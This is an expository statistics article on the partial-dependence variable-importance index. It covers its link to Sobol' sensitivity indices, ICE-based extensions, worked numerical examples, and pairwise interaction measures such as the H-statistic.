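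The package can also calculate the ICE-based index, which averages the standard deviations of the individual curves. Greenwell and Boehmke thought this was probably the safest choice in general. They mentioned accumulated local effects as another possible basis for the index but had not really tested this option. Another function puts a small partial dependence plot next to each score in a table, so readers can see the direction and shape of an effect along with its size.

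Seldon's Python library Alibi has a class called *PartialDependenceVariance*. Its module, *alibi.explainers.pd_variance*, describes the measure as the variance within the partial dependence function and cites the 2018 preprint. By default, the grid contains every distinct value of an input, or 100 evenly spaced points if there are more than 100. An input with 100 distinct values and one with 101 can therefore receive quite different weights. Users can limit the grid to certain percentiles to exclude outliers, or choose the points themselves. Using many quantiles as grid points would bring the result close to the frequency-weighted version.

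Engineering researchers also apply the index to surrogate models of slow simulations. Saves and colleagues include it in a workflow for exploring complex simulations and demonstrate it on a hybrid-electric aircraft and a model of urban segregation. They report the variance of the curve for numerical inputs and a quarter of its range for categorical ones. These have different units, so an analyst has to take the square root of the variance before comparing them. If the curve for a numerical input has a standard deviation of 3 and the curve for a categorical input has a range of 12, both inputs should score 3, but without the square root the numerical input would score 9.

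Palar and colleagues list the index among the methods of global sensitivity analysis in their 2026 survey. Their text describes it as a standard deviation, but their formula defines a variance. They give an example with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁,

where both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The partial dependence on x₁ is sin(1) × sin(x₁) + x₁, and the partial dependence on x₂ is sin(1) × sin(x₂). They report scores of 1.0174 and 0.4398. These are standard deviations, since the exact standard deviations are 1.016 and 0.439, while the variances are 1.033 and 0.193. For x₁ the two measures are almost equal, so a reader could easily miss the difference, but for x₂ the standard deviation is more than twice the variance.

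## How does the index relate to Sobol' indices?

If the inputs are independent, the square of the standard-deviation index is the part of the model's output variance that comes from one input alone. Dividing it by the total output variance gives the first-order Sobol' index. The total Sobol' index also includes variance from the input's interactions with other inputs. Both Sobol' indices are based on functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on.

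Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, trace this splitting to Hoeffding's work in 1948. They see partial dependence as a redevelopment of the same approach and complain that machine-learning researchers did not fully credit the older work. The two approaches differ slightly, though, because partial dependence can be computed for any inputs, but its link to the variance of the output depends on the inputs being independent.

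### Splitting a function into parts

The table of nine predictions from the three-case example illustrates the method. The model is x₁ × x₂, where x₁ can be 1, 2 or 3 and x₂ can be 0, 2 or 4. Suppose now that all nine combinations are equally common, which makes the inputs independent.

The constant f₀ is the average prediction, which is 4. The term for x₁ is its partial dependence function minus the constant:

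f₁(x₁) = PD(x₁) − f₀.

The partial dependence on x₁ is 2, 4 and 6, so f₁ is −2, 0 and 2. In the same way, the partial dependence on x₂ is 0, 4 and 8, and f₂ is −4, 0 and 4. The term for the pair is whatever their joint partial dependence contains beyond these parts:

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = PD(x₁, x₂) − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀.

This model has only two inputs, so their joint partial dependence is the model itself, and f₁₂ equals (x₁ − 2) × (x₂ − 2).

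| x₁ | x₂ | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ | Sum (the prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

With more inputs, the term for any set of inputs is likewise their joint partial dependence minus the terms for all smaller sets within it, including the constant. A model with p inputs has 2^p terms, or 1,024 for ten inputs, but many may be zero. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) describes the method for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1 and notes that it extends easily to other distributions, as long as the inputs are independent.

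### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances if no two terms are correlated. The terms above are uncorrelated because each averages zero over any one of its inputs when the others stay fixed. For example, in the three rows with x₁ = 3, f₁ is always 2 and f₁₂ is −2, 0 and 2, so their products are −4, 0 and 4, which average zero. The products also average zero at each of the other values of x₁, so f₁ and f₁₂ are uncorrelated.

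This argument assumes that the inputs are independent. If high values of x₁ usually came with high values of x₂, the row with the product 4 would count more than the row with −4, and the products would no longer average to zero.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, give the general derivation in four steps. They write the function as the sum of its terms and square both sides, subtract the square of the constant, take the expectation, and use the fact that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The products of different terms vanish when they take the expectation, which leaves

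Var(f) = V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + … ,

where V₁ is the variance of f₁, V₁₂ is the variance of f₁₂, and so on.

In the example, V₁ is 2.67, V₂ is 10.67 and V₁₂ is 1.78. They add up to 15.11, the variance of the nine predictions. Each variance is the sum of squares divided by the number of values, rather than by that number minus one, because the nine rows are the whole distribution and not a sample. The standard deviation of the curve for x₁ is therefore 1.63 here instead of 2.

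### The first-order index

The first-order Sobol' index of an input is its own variance term divided by the total:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f).

Since fᵢ differs from the partial dependence function only by a constant, the two have the same variance. Vᵢ is therefore the square of the standard-deviation index Iᵢ, and

Sᵢ = Iᵢ² / Var(f).

In the example, the first-order index is 0.18 for x₁ and 0.71 for x₂, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.12 (figures are rounded). Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, describe the standard-deviation index as an unnormalised first-order effect. They warn against reading it as a share of the variance before dividing by the total.

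The identity holds only if the index is a true standard deviation over the distribution of the input. The default version by Greenwell and colleagues can violate this condition because it gives rare and common values equal weight and, for categorical inputs, uses a quarter of the range instead of the standard deviation.

Textbooks usually define Sᵢ as the variance of the conditional mean curve divided by the total variance. If the inputs are independent, using the partial dependence function instead gives the same value, because the two curves coincide. The values differ when the inputs are correlated. In the earlier linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the input that the model doesn't use has a share of 0.81 by the textbook formula and 0 by partial dependence.

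The first-order index can also be understood as the expected fall in the output's variance from fixing the input's value. The actual change depends on the value chosen. In the example, fixing x₁ at 1 lowers the variance from 15.11 to 2.67, but fixing it at 3 raises it to 24. The average variance over the three values of x₁ is 12.44, which is lower than the original variance by V₁.

An analyst can also use the variance of a joint partial dependence function, which *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls the closed Sobol' index of a set of inputs. The paper shows that this index equals the sum of the variance terms for all subsets of those inputs. For a pair, the sum is V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂, so subtracting the variances of the two single-input curves leaves the variance of the interaction.

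### The total index

The total Sobol' index adds up every term that involves the input. With three inputs, the total index of the first is

T₁ = (V₁ + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + V₁₂₃) / Var(f).

In the two-input example it is (2.67 + 1.78) / 15.11 = 0.29 for x₁ and 0.82 for x₂.

The total index can also be defined without splitting the function, as the average variance that remains when all the other inputs are known, divided by the total variance. Fixing the other inputs and varying the remaining one produces an ICE curve, so the numerator is the average variance of the ICE curves, whereas the ICE-based index averages their standard deviations. For x₁ in the example, the ICE curves have variances of 0, 2.67 and 10.67, which average to 4.44, equal to V₁ + V₁₂.

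First-order and total Sobol' indices suit different decisions. Scholbeck and colleagues distinguish between finding the most important inputs (factor prioritisation) and finding inputs that hardly matter (factor fixing). A first-order index helps with prioritisation, for example when engineers have to choose which uncertain quantity to measure more precisely. Factor fixing requires the total index, because an input with a first-order index of zero may still have strong interactions.

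First-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall comes from interactions. Total indices add up to at least 1, because each interaction counts towards every input in it. As Palar and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, the total indices add up to exactly 1 only if the model has no interactions. Francom and Nachtsheim prefer a variance-based form of Shapley values when an analyst needs shares that include interactions and still add up to 1. For a pair of independent inputs, this method gives each input half of their interaction, so x₁ would get 0.24 and x₂ would get 0.76.

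### A worked example with five inputs

The formula that Greenwell and colleagues used in their main simulation is a more demanding example. Without the noise, it is

f = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

where all inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

x₃, x₄ and x₅ each appear in a separate term of the sum, so the partial dependence function for each input equals that term plus a constant. A uniform input on [0, 1] has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of 10x₄ is 100/12 = 8.33 and that of 5x₅ is 25/12 = 2.08. For x₃, the mean of (x₃ − 0.5)² is 1/12 and the mean of (x₃ − 0.5)⁴ is 1/80, so the variance of 20(x₃ − 0.5)² is 400 × (1/80 − 1/144) = 2.22.

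The input x₁ appears only in the sine, together with x₂. Averaging the sine over x₂ gives

PD(x₁) = 10(1 − cos(πx₁)) / (πx₁) + a constant.

Apart from the constant, this curve starts at 0, reaches about 7.2 near x₁ = 0.74 and falls to 6.4 at x₁ = 1. Numerical integration gives a variance of 4.70. The curve for x₂ is identical, because swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the formula.

The sine as a whole has a variance of 11.19. Subtracting 4.70 for each of the two inputs leaves 1.79 for their interaction.

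| Term | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total variance | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 8.33 | 2.89 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| x₁ | 4.70 | 2.17 | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| x₂ | 4.70 | 2.17 | 0.197 | 0.272 |
| x₃ | 2.22 | 1.49 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| x₅ | 2.08 | 1.44 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 1.79 | 1.34 | 0.075 | – |
| Whole function | 23.83 | 4.88 | 1 | – |

For each of the five inputs, the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve is the standard-deviation index, and the curve's share of the output variance is the first-order Sobol' index. For x₃, x₄ and x₅, the first-order and total indices are equal because these inputs have no interactions.

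The 2018 preprint has a misprint in its formula for the joint partial dependence on x₁ and x₄, with 12 in two places where it should have 60. The error shrinks the part that depends on x₁ to a fifth of its correct size, so readers who check these figures against that formula would get an index of only 0.43 for x₁.

Palar and colleagues (2025) report the index and both Sobol' indices for almost the same function. They subtract 5x₅ instead of adding it, which reverses the slope of the line for x₅ but leaves every variance unchanged.

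| Input | Index, exact | Index, published | First-order, exact | First-order, published | Total, exact | Total, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.168 | 2.176 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| x₂ | 2.168 | 2.175 | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.272 | 0.271 |
| x₃ | 1.491 | 1.509 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| x₄ | 2.887 | 2.908 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| x₅ | 1.443 | 1.454 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

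The published values are all close to the exact ones, but the standard-deviation indices are slightly too high for every input. The grid may be the reason, as with the linear model earlier, because 201 evenly spaced points that include both ends of the range would give exactly the published values for x₃, x₄ and x₅. The published share for the interaction, 0.076, is also close to the exact value.

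### Standard deviations and shares

Standard deviations have the same units as the output, but they don't sum to the standard deviation of the whole function. In the example, the five indices sum to 10.2, more than twice the function's standard deviation.

Variances add up, so we can use them to calculate shares of the total variation, such as the 35% that comes from x₄ alone. Palar and colleagues recommend using variances to divide up the total and standard deviations to interpret results in the original units.

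To convert an index into a share, the analyst divides it by the standard deviation of the model's predictions and squares the result. For x₄, 2.89 / 4.88 is 0.59, and its square is 0.35.

Shares of variance also depend on the scale of the output, because a change of scale can remove an interaction. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that the delta index, a sensitivity measure based on the output's whole distribution, doesn't change under such a transformation. When they applied both kinds of measure to a model of the strength of metals under strain, the second and third most important inputs swapped places between the two rankings.

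### Estimating first-order indices from data

In many studies, the true relation between inputs and outcome is unknown and the researcher has only a fixed set of observations. Vannucci proposed a way to estimate first-order indices in this situation in October 2026. It has four steps:

1. Fit a machine-learning model to one part of the data, the training set.
2. Compute the partial dependence function of this model on the other part, the test set, at K quantiles of the input.
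3. Take the sample variance of the K heights.
4. Divide it by the sample variance of the model's predictions on the test set.

In Vannucci's setting, the outcome is the sum of a systematic part f(X), which depends on the inputs, and random noise. The method estimates an input's share of the variance of f(X) alone. In the five-input example, adding noise with a variance of 1 would raise the variance of the outcome to 24.83. x₄'s share of that variance would be 0.336, but the share that the method estimates would still be 0.350.

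Vannucci proves that the estimate approaches the correct value with more data and a finer grid, under two demanding assumptions and some technical conditions such as bounded predictions. The inputs must be independent, and the fitted model's mean squared error, measured against the systematic part, must shrink to zero as the training set grows. Vannucci gives random forests as an example of a method that meets the second condition, but only for additive functions, so the theorem doesn't establish which kinds of model are good enough when there are interactions.

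The simulations test how well the method works with 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. Vannucci repeated each of them 500 times with a small neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. One test case was the Ishigami function,

f = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 × x₃⁴ × sin(x₁),

with each input uniform between −π and π. The others in the table are Sobol's G function, a product with eight inputs, and the Oakley–O'Hagan function, which has 15.

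| Function and input | Exact first-order index | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami, x₁ | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.335 |
| Ishigami, x₂ | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.380 | 0.426 |
| Ishigami, x₃ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| G function, x₁ | 0.717 | 0.747 | 0.822 | 0.782 |
| G function, x₂ | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| Oakley–O'Hagan, x₁₂ | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.195 |

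The neural network came closest. Vannucci writes that all three kinds of model identify the correct ranking, but the random forest wrongly ranked x₁ above x₂ for the Ishigami function. Its settings may partly explain this. With three inputs, they allowed each split in a tree to consider only one, chosen at random, which makes it hard to fit a complicated function.

These errors follow from the method's design. Both the numerator and the denominator come from the fitted model, so the estimate describes that model's variance and is only as accurate as the fit. Errors fell for all three kinds of model when Vannucci increased the training set from 200 to 2,000 cases. Increasing the grid from 50 to 100 quantiles also helped noticeably, but going to 150 made little further difference.

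Vannucci also tested the method on 500 randomly generated functions with ten inputs. The average error in the first-order index was 0.012 for boosted trees, 0.014 for the neural network and 0.019 for the random forest. The estimated rankings agreed closely with the reference rankings, and the average rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.96. The random forest's trouble with the Ishigami function therefore doesn't seem typical.

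Further simulations used dependent inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one, six inputs influenced a seventh, and the outcome was three times the seventh input plus noise. The method correctly gave the first six inputs indices near zero. The seventh input's index was 1.09 with the neural network, 1.05 with boosted trees and 0.65 with the random forest.

The excess over 1 in this simulation must come from estimation error, because the systematic part depends on a single input and the exact ratio is 1. One possible source is the extra weight that a grid of quantiles can give to the extremes, as described earlier. Vannucci attributes values above 1 to dependence between the inputs, which can have this effect in other models. For the model x₁ − x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 5, because the inputs nearly cancel and the predictions vary much less than either curve.

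### The blood pressure application

Vannucci applied the method to the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The models predicted the systolic blood pressure of 4,178 people from eight inputs. The table gives estimates averaged over 100 random splits of the data into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

| Input | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
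| Age | 0.637 | 0.403 | 0.566 |
| Body mass index | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Height | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Sleep | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| Total cholesterol | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| Pulse | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Income relative to the poverty line | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Age ranks first by a wide margin in all three models, but its estimated share ranges from 40% to 64%. The data are the same, so the difference comes from the choice of model. The order of the other inputs is much less certain. HDL cholesterol ranks second in the neural network and sixth in the random forest, and the neural network's estimate for it varied widely between splits, with a mean of 0.087 and a standard deviation of 0.068.

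The shares add up to 0.80 for the random forest, 0.63 for boosted trees and 0.86 for the neural network. If the inputs were independent, the remainder would be the share of interactions. But inputs such as age, body mass index and cholesterol are correlated in real populations, so the remainder can't be interpreted that simply here. Vannucci presents the application as an illustration and draws no medical conclusions from it.

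The paper pairs the first-order estimate with a second measure, the trigger index. To compute it, Vannucci refits the model with many random subsets of the inputs and measures how much the prediction error depends on whether a given input is available. This can reveal inputs that affect the output only through interactions. In the Ishigami function, x₃ has a first-order index of zero but a trigger index of about 0.20. For blood pressure, age ranked first on both measures, but their rank correlation across all eight inputs was only 0.70 for the random forest and 0.55 for boosted trees.

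### What the estimates cost

The standard way to estimate Sobol' indices uses random samples and doesn't compute any curves. The analyst draws two independent samples, A and B, each with N rows and a column for each of the p inputs. For each input, the analyst then makes a copy of A and replaces that input's column with the one from B. Evaluating the model on every row of A, B and the p copies takes N(p + 2) runs.

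Each copy differs from A in only one input, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that this input causes, alone and in interactions. This is the numerator of the total index. The copy shares only that input with B, so half the average squared difference between the outputs of the copy and B is the variance that the input alone can't explain. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the numerator of the first-order index. Both indices for every input therefore come from the same runs.

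Computing all the partial dependence functions with the general algorithm takes p × N × K predictions, if N is also the number of cases. With ten inputs, 10,000 cases and 100 grid values, this is 10 million predictions, compared with 120,000 for the standard design. The extra predictions provide the shape of every curve, which the standard design doesn't. For tree-based models, the faster exact methods described earlier avoid most of the extra work.

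For slow simulations, even the standard design often takes too long. Francom and Nachtsheim compared several methods on their ten-input model of metal strength. They got reference values from two million runs with FAST, which replaces high-dimensional averages with simpler calculations on waves. With only about 1,000 runs, FAST was unreliable, and a version of the standard design gave fairly uncertain estimates.

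Sobol' indices computed from a surrogate model fitted to 1,000 simulation runs matched the reference values. In these estimates, one input alone accounted for about 70% of the variance, and its interaction with another input accounted for 6%. The surrogate was a Bayesian version of MARS, the method of bent lines described earlier, which has exact formulas for the averages the indices require. Estimating the indices directly from the simulation became more accurate only with tens of thousands of runs. This result is for one fairly smooth model, and a surrogate that fits badly would make the indices inaccurate.

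Vannucci's method uses a fitted model in the same way, but the data come from observations instead of planned runs. Vannucci's reason for using it is that researchers can't run the standard design on a patient registry or a survey. But they can run that design on the fitted model by drawing each input's values separately from the data. With eight inputs and N = 1,000, the design would take 10,000 predictions, compared with 800,000 for curves with 100 grid values. It would also provide the total indices, although small indices would be quite uncertain with so few predictions.

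## What does the index miss when inputs interact?

The standard-deviation index measures how much the average prediction varies with an input. If raising an input increases some predictions and lowers others, these changes can cancel out in the average. The index can then be close to zero even if the input strongly affects every prediction.

### An example of cancellation

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* illustrates the problem with the model

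f = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × [x₃ > 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. When x₃ is positive, the prediction rises by 5 for each unit of x₂. When x₃ is negative, it falls by 5.

Since x₃ is positive in half the cases, the average slope for x₂ is zero and its partial dependence curve is flat. The curve for x₃ is also flat, because moving x₃ from negative to positive adds 10x₂ to the prediction, and x₂ averages zero. Only the curve for x₁ is sloped, with a slope of 0.2. Since x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, its standard deviation is 1/√3, or 0.58, so its index is 0.2 × 0.58, or 0.12.

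| Input | Standard-deviation index | First-order Sobol' index | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.998 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.998 |

By this index, x₁ is the only input that matters, but x₁ accounts for less than 0.2% of the output variance. The rest comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃.

The same thing happens when a model learns the formula from data. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 noisy cases and fitted a boosted tree model to them. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, although a scatter plot of the same data clearly showed a relationship. The ICE curves, which each show how the prediction for one case changes with x₂, rose for some cases and fell for others.

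Partial cancellation also occurs in real data. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the average curve for home age is almost flat. The ICE curves show that predicted prices tend to rise with age in districts where homes have more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. Across all ages, these differences add up to as much as 14% of the range of observed prices.

### Measuring the curves before averaging them

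An analyst can avoid the cancellation by calculating the standard deviation of each ICE curve before averaging. Palar and colleagues (2025) do this and report two numbers for each input. The ICE-based index is the mean of these standard deviations over the cases, and the other number, here called the spread, is their standard deviation over the cases. The *vip* package already offered the mean, but the spread adds information about how much the size of the effect varies between cases.

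In the cancellation example, each ICE curve for x₂ is a straight line with a slope of 5 or −5. Either slope gives a standard deviation of 5/√3 ≈ 2.89, so the curves' standard deviations have a mean of 2.89 and a spread of 0.

An ICE curve for x₃ is a step from −5x₂ to 5x₂, shifted by a constant. Each height covers half of the range of x₃, so the curve's standard deviation is 5 times the absolute value of x₂. This is 0 when x₂ = 0 and 5 when x₂ = 1. Over all cases, these standard deviations have a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 1.44.

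| Input | Standard-deviation index | ICE-based index | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2.89 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 2.50 | 1.44 |

Palar and colleagues report ICE-based indices of 2.908 for x₂ and 2.505 for x₃. An evenly spaced grid of 201 points would produce this small excess, as with their results for the five-input function in the previous section.

### What a spread of zero means

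Both x₁ and x₂ have a spread of zero. The ICE curves for x₁ are parallel because x₁ has no interactions, so their standard deviations are equal. The curves for x₂ slope in opposite directions, but their standard deviations are also equal because standard deviation doesn't depend on a line's direction. A spread of zero therefore means only that the input's effect has the same size in every case. The gap between the two indices for x₂, 0 and 2.89, shows the interaction.

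The gap can also miss an interaction. In the three-case example from the first section, the ICE curves for x₁ have standard deviations of 2, 0 and 4. Their mean is 2, the same as the standard-deviation index, although x₁ and x₂ interact. Palar and colleagues write that equal values indicate no interaction, but by one of their own theorems, the two indices are also equal when the model is a product g(x_S) × h(x_C) and h is never negative, because each ICE curve is then g multiplied by a non-negative number. In the example, the spread, which is 2, reveals the interaction.

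Palar and colleagues also check whether an interaction changes the direction or shape of an effect. They calculate the correlation between each ICE curve and the partial dependence curve, then take the standard deviation of these correlations across the cases.

Suppose the bracket in the cancellation example is [x₃ > −0.4] instead of [x₃ > 0]. The prediction now rises with x₂ in 70% of cases and falls in 30%, so the average curve has a slope of 2. The standard-deviation index for x₂ is 1.15, while the ICE-based index is still 2.89 and the spread is still 0. The rising lines have a correlation of 1 with the average curve, and the falling lines have a correlation of −1. The standard deviation of these correlations is 0.92, close to its maximum of 1, which shows that the average curve slopes the wrong way for many cases.

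A low value doesn't rule out an interaction, because curves that are stretched versions of one another all have a correlation of 1 with their average. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, so an input that barely changes the output can have a high value.

If the average curve is flat, as in the original example, the correlation is undefined. Small numerical errors can make a flat curve slightly bumpy, which produces a meaningless correlation. Palar and colleagues therefore leave out the correlation when the standard-deviation index is less than 0.5% of the ICE-based index. One sentence of their paper states this rule in reverse, but they apply it correctly in the example.

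### The order of the measures

The standard-deviation index can never exceed the ICE-based index, which in turn can never exceed the square root of the mean variance of the ICE curves:

SD of the average curve ≤ mean of the SDs ≤ √(mean of the variances).

For independent inputs, the mean variance on the right is the numerator of the total Sobol' index, as the previous section showed.

To prove the first inequality, take two curves a and b whose correlation is r. The variance of their sum is

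SD(a + b)² = SD(a)² + SD(b)² + 2r × SD(a) × SD(b).

Since r is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most [SD(a) + SD(b)]², so the standard deviation of the sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. Adding more curves one at a time extends this to n curves. Dividing both sides by n then shows that the standard deviation of the average curve is at most the average of the standard deviations.

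For the second inequality, let s₁, …, s_n be the standard deviations of the n curves. The mean of their squares minus the square of their mean is the variance of these n numbers, which can't be negative. So the mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean, and taking square roots completes the proof.

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums, and the argument, known as Minkowski's inequality, requires only that the model's output has a finite variance. Palar and colleagues prove the first inequality for models that are finite sums of products, where each product multiplies a function of the studied input by a function of the other inputs. These models include all polynomials. They leave the general case as a conjecture and mention neural networks with several hidden layers as a type of model that their proof doesn't cover. The argument above also covers these networks.

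The second step also links the ICE-based index to the total Sobol' index:

(ICE-based index)² + spread² = numerator of the total Sobol' index.

In the cancellation example, the total Sobol' index ranks x₂ and x₃ equally because both have a numerator of 8.33 (2.89² + 0² for x₂ and 2.50² + 1.44² for x₃). The ICE-based index ranks x₂ first.

The identity shows that the ICE-based index and the total Sobol' index summarise the same set of ICE curves. The ICE-based index averages the curves' standard deviations, while the total Sobol' index averages the squares of those deviations, which gives more weight to cases with large effects. This is a simpler account of the different rankings than that of Palar and colleagues, who attribute them to fundamentally different approaches, one based on responses in individual cases and the other on shares of variance.

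Averaging standard deviations instead of variances can reverse a ranking. Suppose one input's ICE curves have a standard deviation of 10 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, and another's have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case. The ICE-based index, which averages the standard deviations, is 0.1 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. The square root of the mean variance is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Someone who wants the typical effect may prefer the ICE-based index, but an engineer looking for rare dangerous responses should not rely on it alone.

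By the identity, if the gap between the two indices and the spread are both zero, all three quantities in the chain are equal. The total and first-order Sobol' indices are then equal too, so the input has no interactions.

### A wind turbine and an airfoil

Palar and colleagues applied their measures to two engineering problems. For each, they replaced the slow simulation with a surrogate model called a polynomial chaos expansion, which is a sum of polynomials in the inputs.

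The first problem is about a sideways bending force at the base of a floating wind turbine's tower. The five inputs are wind speed, wind direction, wave height, wave period, and the direction of the wind relative to the platform. Palar and colleagues fitted the surrogate to 2,000 simulations, and it explained 97% of the variance in another 500.

Wind speed ranked first on every measure. Wind direction ranked slightly above wave height on the standard-deviation and ICE-based indices. It was only about half as important as wave height when measured by averaged SHAP values, which give the mean size of an input's contribution to individual predictions. The true ranking isn't known, so this disagreement doesn't show which measure is better.

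| Input | Standard deviation of the ICE-to-average correlations |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.058 |
| Wind direction | 0.275 |
| Wave height | 0.160 |
| Wave period | 0.444 |
| Wind direction relative to the platform | 0.573 |

Wind speed has a low value, so its average curve describes the trend in most cases well. The two inputs with the least influence have the highest values. Their curves change shape from case to case, but these inputs hardly change the prediction.

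The strongest interaction was between wind direction and wave height. The curve for wave height has two peaks, which are much more pronounced when the wind direction variable is high. The largest bending forces occur when both wind variables are high and the wave height is near one of these peaks. An engineer who looked only at the average curve for wave height would underestimate the force in these conditions.

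The second problem was the drag on an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. Its nine inputs are the angle of attack and four shape coefficients each for the lower and upper surfaces. The data came from simulations of 510 airfoils at 13 angles each. The surrogate explained 99.4% of the variance in 630 test simulations. If Palar and colleagues chose the test simulations at random, most of the test airfoils also appeared in the training data at other angles, so the surrogate may be less accurate for new shapes.

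All the measures ranked the angle of attack as the most important input, followed by the second, third and first coefficients of the upper surface. They differed only on the order of the less influential inputs. The standard-deviation index would therefore have been good enough to find the main causes of drag in this case.

The standard-deviation index was less reliable for the lower surface. For the first three lower-surface coefficients, it was noticeably lower than the ICE-based index because opposite effects partly cancelled in the average curve. The fourth coefficient had the most variable correlations, with a standard deviation of 0.829. Raising it increased drag at positive angles of attack and reduced drag at lower angles. Its average curve was nearly flat, so a designer could easily conclude that the coefficient doesn't matter, even though its best value depends on the angle at which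 the wing will fly.

### Measuring the interaction of a pair

The ICE-based measures can show that an input interacts with others, but not which ones. Two common measures of pairwise interaction start from the joint partial dependence function PD(x_j, x_k), which averages over all inputs except x_j and x_k.

Greenwell and colleagues proposed the first in the same 2018 paper as the standard-deviation index. For each value of x_k, the analyst calculates the standard deviation of the joint function along x_j. If the inputs don't interact, this is the same at every value of x_k. The analyst therefore takes the standard deviation of these results over x_k, repeats the calculation with the two inputs swapped, and averages the two numbers:

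G = ½ × [SD over x_k of (SD along x_j) + SD over x_j of (SD along x_k)].

The other measure is the Friedman–Popescu H-statistic, which dates from 2008. It compares the joint function with the sum of the two single-input functions, after subtracting the mean from each. *h2_pairwise*, a documentation page for the R package hstats, gives the formula as

H² = mean of [PD(x_j, x_k) − PD(x_j) − PD(x_k)]² / mean of PD(x_j, x_k)²,

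where both means are over the cases. Without an interaction, the joint function is the sum of the other two and H is 0. For independent inputs, the formula can also be written with the variance terms of functional ANOVA:

H² = V_jk / (V_j + V_k + V_jk).

H² is the interaction's share of the variance of the pair's joint function, not of the whole model's output. The square root of its numerator, called unnormalised H here, is in the units of the prediction.

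The table compares the three measures on four functions, using exact values. All inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

| Function and pair | H | G | Unnormalised H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation example, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 0.72 | 2.89 |
| [x₁ × x₂ > 0], x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

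In the cancellation example, one of the two terms in G is zero because the standard deviation along x₂ is 2.89 whatever the value of x₃. Only the other term reflects the interaction. The second function comes from *PartialDependenceVariance*, a guide to Seldon's software. Its prediction is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. At any fixed value of one input, the prediction is 1 over half the range of the other and 0 over the rest, so the standard deviation is always 0.5. G is therefore 0, although the function consists entirely of an interaction. The guide calls the method rather heuristic because Greenwell and colleagues gave no rigorous justification for it.

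The last two functions have the same interaction term, x₁x₂, but the one with the smaller coefficient for x₁ alone has a higher H and a lower G. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found this pattern in simulations with four inputs, and the two functions here follow from theirs by averaging. In another of their settings, the main effects were very small and H was close to 1 for two pairs, even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other. H is a share, so it is close to 1 whenever an interaction makes up nearly all of its pair's effect, however strong the interaction is. Large main effects can hide an interaction. In a simulation with ten inputs, H failed to detect a real interaction in most of 30 repetitions, which Herbinger and colleagues attribute to the large main effect of one of the inputs.

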